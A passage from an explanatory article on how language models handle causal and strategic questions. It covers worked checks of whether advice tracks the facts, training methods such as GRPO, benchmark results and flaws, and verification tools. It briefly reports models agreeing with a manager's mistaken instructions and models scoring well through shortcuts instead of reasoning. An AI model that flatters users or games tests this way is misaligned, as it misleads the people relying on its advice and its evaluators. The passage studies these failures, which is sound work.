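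The crowdfunding forecasts were checked against what happened, which makes them better evidence than an earlier experiment by Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024). In that experiment, models generated and evaluated strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors, but the quality of the strategies was judged by how evaluators rated written plans. The consultants' experiment shows that a well-written recommendation can be wrong. But a forecast of which venture will raise money doesn't show what any one venture should do differently.

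Felin also objects that forecasts can be accurate on average and still miss the cases that matter most. He cites Bonelli's finding that venture capitalists who adopted machine learning tools invested more in companies that resembled past successes and less in the unusual ones that occasionally become enormous.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 conventional ventures cost $1 million each, and 40 of them return $3 million each while the rest return nothing, for a total of $120 million. Another 100 unusual ventures cost the same, but 98 return nothing and two return $100 million each, for a total of $200 million. A forecaster who predicts that every unusual venture will fail is right 98% of the time, but an investor who follows the forecasts misses the better investment. Bonelli's study shows why a test of strategic foresight should count the value of the decisions as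 well as the number of correct predictions. The study concerns older predictive tools, so it doesn't show that language models have the same problem.

### A worked check

A manager cannot wait for this dispute to end, but can test whether a model's advice depends on the facts of the case. An invented company that makes cardboard boxes shows how. The prompt gives the model these facts:

- The company sells a million boxes a year and would sell the same number whatever it decides.
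- It can afford only one of two projects, which cost the same.
- A new machine would cut the cost of each box by 8 cents.
- A printing line would let it print designs on its boxes, at an extra cost of 5 cents each.
- In a trial, buyers paid 20 cents more for printed boxes than for plain ones.

The machine would add $80,000 a year to profits, and the printing line would add 1,000,000 × (0.20 − 0.05) = $150,000, so the model should recommend printing. Printing is also the more fashionable answer because it makes the product distinctive, so a model could recommend it for that reason without relying on the facts of the case.

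**Swap the options.** The manager asks again in a new conversation, with the printing line before the machine. The recommendation should stay the same.

The manager then reverses the deciding fact by rewriting the last line so that buyers paid no more for printed boxes than for plain ones. Printing would now lose $50,000 a year, so the model should recommend the machine. The manager tries this version in both orders too.

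| What the model relies on | Buyers pay 20 cents more | Buyers pay nothing more |
|---|---|---|
| The trial result | Printing in both orders | Machine in both orders |
| A liking for distinctive products | Printing in both orders | Printing in both orders |
| The order of the options | Whichever comes first | Whichever comes first |

As with scoring by pairs, the manager should look for the whole pattern in the first row. A model that guessed would produce that pattern once in 16 attempts on average, so asking each version several times is worthwhile. If the model recommends both projects, it has ignored the budget.

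**A manager can test advice by asking what would change it.** This time the manager leaves out the trial result and asks what observation would reverse the recommendation. A vague answer, such as "monitor customer feedback", is of little use because almost any feedback would fit either project. A good answer specifies the missing quantity and a threshold. For example, printing beats the machine only if buyers pay more than 13 cents extra, because printing costs 5 cents and the machine would have saved 8.

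The manager can then check whether the model's advice follows its own rule by telling it that buyers paid 10 cents more. Printing would add $50,000, less than the machine would, so the model should recommend the machine. If it gives the 13-cent threshold and still recommends printing, its explanation doesn't match its advice.

Ideally, the model would ask about the price before recommending anything. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 30 business scenarios with ambiguous instructions. When people cleared up the ambiguities first, the advice improved, especially in how well it followed the stated constraints. An automated judge that the researchers had checked against human ratings scored the written advice, so the study did not measure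 whether following it led to better business results.

Some of the models in that study also went along with a manager's mistaken instructions, while others challenged them. The box maker's manager can test for this by adding "I'm already convinced that we should print" to the version in which printing loses money. The model should still recommend the machine.

Real decisions are usually less clear-cut, and the manager has to judge which fact should settle the matter. If the model doesn't change its advice when that fact changes, it may have ignored the fact, or it may have found a good reason why something else matters more. Asking the model for its reason helps if the manager then also varies the fact it cites. The check also doesn't test whether the two options address the right problem. Mari Sako, in the collection of essays that includes Felin's, argues that strategy begins with deciding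 what the problem is. The box maker's real problem might be that it depends on a single large customer.

The check also does not establish that the facts in the prompt are true. But once the manager knows that the choice depends on 13 cents, the company can offer a few buyers printed boxes from an outside printer and see what they pay before spending money on either project.

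## Reducing reliance on surface features

Developers can train a model to depend less on wording. People who only use the model can choose what goes into the prompt, make the model work in stages, or have a program check its answers. Experiments support all of these to some degree, but in several of them a model could also have raised its score by learning patterns specific to the test.

### Training on questions with checkable answers

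In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model makes several attempts at each question, a program marks the final answers, and training makes the better attempts more likely. GRPO, a common version, compares each attempt's score with the average score for the same question. Suppose 8 of 32 attempts are right, and right answers earn one point and wrong ones zero. The average is 0.25, so training pushes the model towards the right attempts, which are 0.75 above average, and away from the wrong ones, which are 0.25 below. If all 32 are wrong, every attempt scores the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

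The program marks only the final answer, so a shortcut that gets the answer right receives the same reward as a derivation. Whether this training teaches causal reasoning therefore depends on whether shortcuts can answer the questions. Shortcuts work on CLadder, and the small models that Clarke and colleagues trained this way scored above 94% without writing any steps.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, used questions that are harder to answer with shortcuts. Each question gives a causal graph of ten yes/no variables with all its probabilities and asks for the probability of one variable after an observation, an intervention, or both (a counterfactual). The answer must be within 0.01 of the correct probability. The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on 8,000 questions from one of Pearl's three levels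 and tested them on all three. For comparison, they trained the same models to answer immediately.

Reinforcement learning beat answer-only training on association and intervention questions for models with 7 or 32 billion parameters. It also beat answer-only training when these models were tested on a different level of question from the one they were trained on. But reinforcement learning did worse than answer-only training on counterfactuals at every model size, and on all three levels for the 3-billion-parameter model.

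Part of the advantage came from letting the model reason. On association and intervention questions, the 32-billion-parameter model did better when it reasoned without extra training than when it had the training but answered immediately. Reinforcement learning also helped. In a sample of traces marked by o4-mini, the trained models made fewer mistakes such as treating an intervention as an observation. The marking was rough, because o4-mini's judgements matched a human check in only 25 of 30 cases.

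The failures fit how GRPO works. Before training, the smallest model tried to calculate step by step but rarely succeeded, so GRPO had few good attempts to reward. After training, the model often gave a number without calculating anything. None of the counterfactual traces the researchers read used the standard method, which is to work out what the observation implies about the chance factors and then change the variable. Describing the method in the prompt made little difference.

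A model would struggle to pass this test by using shortcuts. Lu and colleagues removed questions where the observation or intervention didn't change the rounded answer, because a model could ignore that information and still be right. They also found that the answer-only models were often roughly right but not exact, as one would expect if they had learned to estimate. However, the questions contain no stories, so the results show that models got better at calculating from a given graph, but not that they can resist misleading names.

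### A 14-billion-parameter model that beat o3

Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, report a much larger gain. They took a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, showed it some worked solutions, and then trained it further in one of five ways on seven types of causal question. These are its scores on an existing benchmark called CaLM:

| Model | Score |
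|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 27.2% |
| After the first worked solutions | 51.0% |
| Further training on worked solutions | 70.2% |
| Further training on pairs of better and worse solutions | 52.4% |
| Further training with GRPO | 93.5% |
| OpenAI's o3, for comparison | 55.4% |

The comparison with o3 is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers built their training questions by replicating CaLM's method. One of the questions they print also has the wrong official answer. "Appearance" is high in 43.58% of cases with low traffic congestion and 5.11% of cases with high congestion, and nothing confounds the two. The program can link variables at random, so the story need not make sense. The question is whether high appearance would have been more likely in the low-congestion cases if congestion had been high. It would have been less likely, by 38.47 percentage points,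 but the official answer is "yes", with an effect of +0.3847.

If CaLM's questions of this type have the same reversal, a model that reasons correctly is marked wrong, while a model trained on similar questions learns to reverse the sign. That would help explain why o3 got only 30% on this type, its lowest score, and the GRPO model got 90%.

Chen and colleagues looked for shortcuts themselves, using five altered versions of the test:

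- *Reworded questions.* GRPO and a similar method, PPO, averaged 85.7%, about 7 points less than on the original wording.
- *No instruction naming the quantity to calculate.* The same two methods averaged 89.6%.
- *Only questions that require adjusting for a confounder.* The GRPO model got 86.5%, and the full-size DeepSeek-R1 got 40.7%.
- *Two irrelevant facts added.* The GRPO model got 92.0%.
- *Two necessary facts removed.* The GRPO model recognised this 86.5% of the time.

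The confounder questions are the most informative, because comparing the treated with the untreated gives the wrong number, so a model could not pass them with the rule that works so well on CLadder. The questions with missing facts are much weaker evidence. The prompt specified what to write if information was missing, and every question was missing some, so a model that always gave that response would have scored 100%. All five versions also started from CaLM questions, so they don't test whether the ability carries over to causal problems from other sources.

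### Training with letters in place of names

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) introduces causality-aware post-training, which removes event names before the model can learn to rely on them. GPT-4o mini replaces each event in a question, such as "the alarm is set", with a random capital letter. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, trains on the altered questions. GPT-4o mini also replaces the events in the test questions this way.

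Gui and Ji tried this on CLadder and on PrOntoQA, a test of logical deduction. With 100 training questions and written reasoning, the results were:

| | Familiar content | Against common sense | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, original names | 68.0% | 68.9% | 62.7% |
| CLadder, letters | 76.0% | 78.0% | 69.4% |
| PrOntoQA, original names | 99.5% | 70.8% | 79.0% |
| PrOntoQA, letters | 87.5% | 82.5% | 81.0% |

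The PrOntoQA results are good evidence that the method works as intended. With the original names, the model was almost perfect on familiar content but lost nearly 29 points when the content went against common sense. With letters in place of the names, it lost only 5. The benefit remained when the researchers trained the model on 90% of the data.

On CLadder, replacing names with letters during training helped when the model was trained on 100 questions, but not when it was trained on 90% of the data. With the larger set, ordinary training did about as well, scoring 95.7% on questions that go against common sense, compared with 94.6% for training with letters. The gain with 100 questions may not reflect causal reasoning either. Replacing names leaves the numbers in the same order, so a model can still compare the first two probabilities, and it may learn to do so sooner when the names are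 gone.

The method also discards information that some problems need. In Pearl's drug example, the reader can tell which table to use from the names "gender" and "blood pressure". If the method replaces both names with "K", a model can answer only if the question states what affects what.

### When the prompt overrides the training

Training on interventions may not help if the prompt contains misleading observations. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) trained very small models (about 26 million parameters) from scratch on artificial worlds. Each prompt contained four records and a question about what Y would be if someone set X to a given value. In the test worlds, raising X raised Y, but a hidden common cause made the two move in opposite directions in observational data, much as in the job-training table.

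Xun raised the share of interventional examples in training from none to all, while the prompts contained only observational records. The models predicted larger effects as the share rose, but they did not get the direction right more often. Models trained without interventional examples predicted the right direction in 50% of worlds, and models trained only on interventional examples did so in 40%.

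The records in the prompt mattered far more. All the models below had fully interventional training, and each saw the same kind of records in training as in the test:

| Records in the prompt | Right direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four observational | 7 of 50 | 14 | 29 |
| Two observational, two experimental | 18 of 50 | 13 | 19 |
| Four experimental | 41 of 50 | 5 | 4 |

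To separate the effect of the prompt from that of training, Xun deleted the observational records from the prompts given to the model trained on mixtures. The model then got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds. When Xun kept the observational records and doubled the experimental ones, it got only 4 of 8 right. The model had evidently learned to use experimental records, but the observational ones interfered.

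When a common cause is hidden, observational records alone are not enough to determine the direction of the effect, so the first row of the table does not really show a failure of reasoning. The mixed prompts are a fairer test. The last row may also overstate reasoning ability. The true effect was positive in all 50 worlds, so a model that always predicted a positive effect would have scored 50 out of 50, and Xun found that the models did lean towards positive effects on CLadder. Such a lean cannot explain the 19 wrong directions with mixed prompts, though.

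A model with 0.93 billion parameters still got the direction wrong in 31.8% of worlds when prompts were mixed, compared with 6% when they contained only experimental records. Even this model is tiny by current standards, and these models learned from numerical records, not ordinary text. Users of a large model can check for the same weakness by giving it the result of a randomised trial and asking for the effect, then asking again with a misleading raw comparison added to the prompt.

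### Graph, adjustment, code

A user can also divide a causal question into steps that are easier to check. For the job-training table, the prompt would ask the model to do the following:

1. **Draw the graph.** The model lists each arrow and quotes the sentence that supports it. In the confounder version, the group affects taking part, and both affect finding work. In the lottery version, taking part affects the group, and both affect finding work.
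2. **Choose what to adjust for.** The model applies the back-door criterion to its graph. In the confounder version it should adjust for the group. In the lottery version it should adjust for nothing, because the programme affects the group and no arrow leads into taking part.
3. **Run code.** The model writes a short program for the formula it has chosen and runs it.

In Python, the two calculations are:

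```
# share of all people, work rate with programme, work rate without
groups = [(0.5, 240/800, 40/200),
          (0.5, 140/200, 480/800)]

confounder = sum(s * (a - b) for s, a, b in groups)   # +0.10
lottery = 380/1000 - 520/1000                         # -0.14
```

Code removes most of the risk of arithmetic mistakes. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Yiu, 2026) reports that models with tools scored 76% to 94% on a task of tracking a long series of changes, compared with 17% to 42% when they only wrote out their reasoning. The task resembles the bookkeeping in a large causal calculation, though it was not itself causal. Code also helped o4-mini in CausalPitfalls, most of all with confounding and selection bias.

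Asking for a graph is not enough if the model has no room to use it. In Caliper, small models that had to fill in a form with the arrows did worse on the original questions. Another limit is that the code calculates whatever the model specifies. In the confounder version, if the model leaves out the arrow from the group to taking part, the back-door criterion requires no adjustment, and the program returns −14, which is correct for that graph but wrong for the question. The quotations in the first step are meant to help a reader notice the missing arrow.

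### Choosing among several answers

Another common remedy is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. This can fail when several answers are right, as with a question about which set of variables is safe to adjust for. Suppose 60% of the answers are right but divide equally among four different sets, and the other 40% all give the same wrong set. Each right set gets 15% of the votes, so the wrong one wins, and asking more times makes this result more certain. Yet there is a more than 99.9% chance (1 − 0.4⁸) that at least one of eight answers is right.

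Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026), in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, built a program called CALVER to find the right one. It gives each answer a point for passing each of six checks:

- The graph is readable and fits the problem.
- The answer addresses the question asked.
- The proposed set of variables passes a test on the graph.
- The derivation has the required form.
- The result survives an independent recalculation.
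- The conclusion follows from the result.

CALVER picks the answer with the most points and breaks ties by taking the earliest. On questions with several right answers, it chose from eight attempts by small and medium-sized models and picked a right answer 42.1% of the time. Voting, a language model judge and two other methods each did so about 30% of the time. A judge with 72 billion parameters did no better than voting.

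In that test, CALVER had the correct graph and applied the same criterion as the marking. The judge also had the graph, so the comparison between them is fair, but a program with the correct graph could have found a valid set without a language model. The more useful results come from problems described in words, where each attempt includes its own graph and CALVER checks the attempt against that. Vaidya and colleagues compared this with extracting one graph from the text and passing it to an exact solver, using the 153 cases at each level of difficulty that both methods could process:

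| How the text describes the graph | One graph and a solver | CALVER |
|---|---|---|
| States every arrow | 92.8% | 83.7% |
| Describes the mechanisms | 96.7% | 82.4% |
| Tells a story with distractions | 83.7% | 85.6% |

When the text is clear, it is therefore better to extract one graph and calculate from it, as in the procedure for the job-training table. CALVER makes more sense when the model interprets the text differently across attempts.

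An answer can get a full score from CALVER and still be wrong. In the confounder version of the job-training question, an attempt that omits the arrow from the group to taking part, adjusts for nothing and reports −14 passes all six checks because it is consistent with its own wrong graph. In the lottery version, an attempt with the correct graph could adjust for the group, report +10 and still get full marks, because the ordinary score's test on the graph, as Vaidya and colleagues define it, does not forbid adjusting for something the treatment affects. They also define a stricter certificate that would reject this attempt, and anyone using the program for questions about effects should require it.

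### Keeping the story away from later steps

When a model writes out its steps, the whole question is still in its prompt, and a familiar story may influence any step. Wang and colleagues, writing about CausalFlip, similarly argue that the steps themselves can follow associations between words. *Causal Chain of Thought* (Gjoreski, 2026) limits the information available at each step. It splits a problem into small sub-questions, arranges them in a graph, and answers each one in a separate prompt that contains only the results that sub-question directly depends on.

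Gjoreski calls the method CausalCoT, the same name as an unrelated prompt that Jin and colleagues wrote for CLadder in 2023. Gjoreski's method is for reasoning problems in general, and "causal" refers to whether each step affects the final answer.

For the confounder version of the job-training question, one prompt would contain only the rates 30% and 20% and ask for the difference, and a second would do the same with 70% and 60%. A third would contain the two differences and the groups' shares, and ask for the weighted average. None of these prompts mentions training or jobs, so the model cannot rely on a belief that training helps.

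Gjoreski reports that changing the intermediate steps affected the answer more often than with the best alternative method, by 12 percentage points on average and up to 21. Accuracy remained competitive with other methods. The main benefit is therefore knowing that the written steps produced the answer, which makes them more worth reading and correcting.

Isolating later steps from the question prevents them from catching an earlier misreading of it. If the model miscopies an employment rate, the later steps use the wrong figure, whereas a model with access to the whole table might have caught the mistake. The story can also still influence how the model splits up the problem, for example by leading it to ignore the groups. The training method in *CASE* (2026) has a similar limit. It blocks the direct route from the instruction to the answer, but the paper acknowledges that information from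 the instruction can still reach the answer through the reasoning.

### When nobody has supplied the graph

None of these remedies can supply a correct graph when nobody has fully described the situation. The experiments mostly avoid this problem. Lu and colleagues give the model the whole graph, and the question Chen and colleagues print rules out unmentioned factors. For one of their main tests with problems written in words, Vaidya and colleagues kept only descriptions from which the original graph could be recovered.

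Real descriptions leave things out. If the job-training question gave only the table, a model could draw either graph, because both would fit the data perfectly. It might choose the confounder graph because agencies often steer the long-term unemployed towards training, but that would be a guess about this agency based on what other agencies do.

Without assumptions about who took part, we can conclude very little from the table. If everyone had taken part, the 380 participants who found work would still have found it, and anywhere from none to all of the 1,000 non-participants would have too, so the share in work would be between 19% and 69%. By the same reasoning, the share would be between 26% and 76% if no one had taken part. The effect could therefore be anything from −57 points (19 − 76) to +43 (69 − 26).

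Facts about the agency can narrow that range, but more training or more attempts cannot. A user can ask the model for every graph that fits the description, run the calculation for each, and see whether the results differ enough to change the decision. Here the results are +10 and −14, so the official needs to find out how the agency chose participants and when it recorded their groups. Even the confounder version has a single answer only because its description rules out anything else that affected both who took part and who found work. In a real programme, motivation, which the table doesn't record, might well have affected both.
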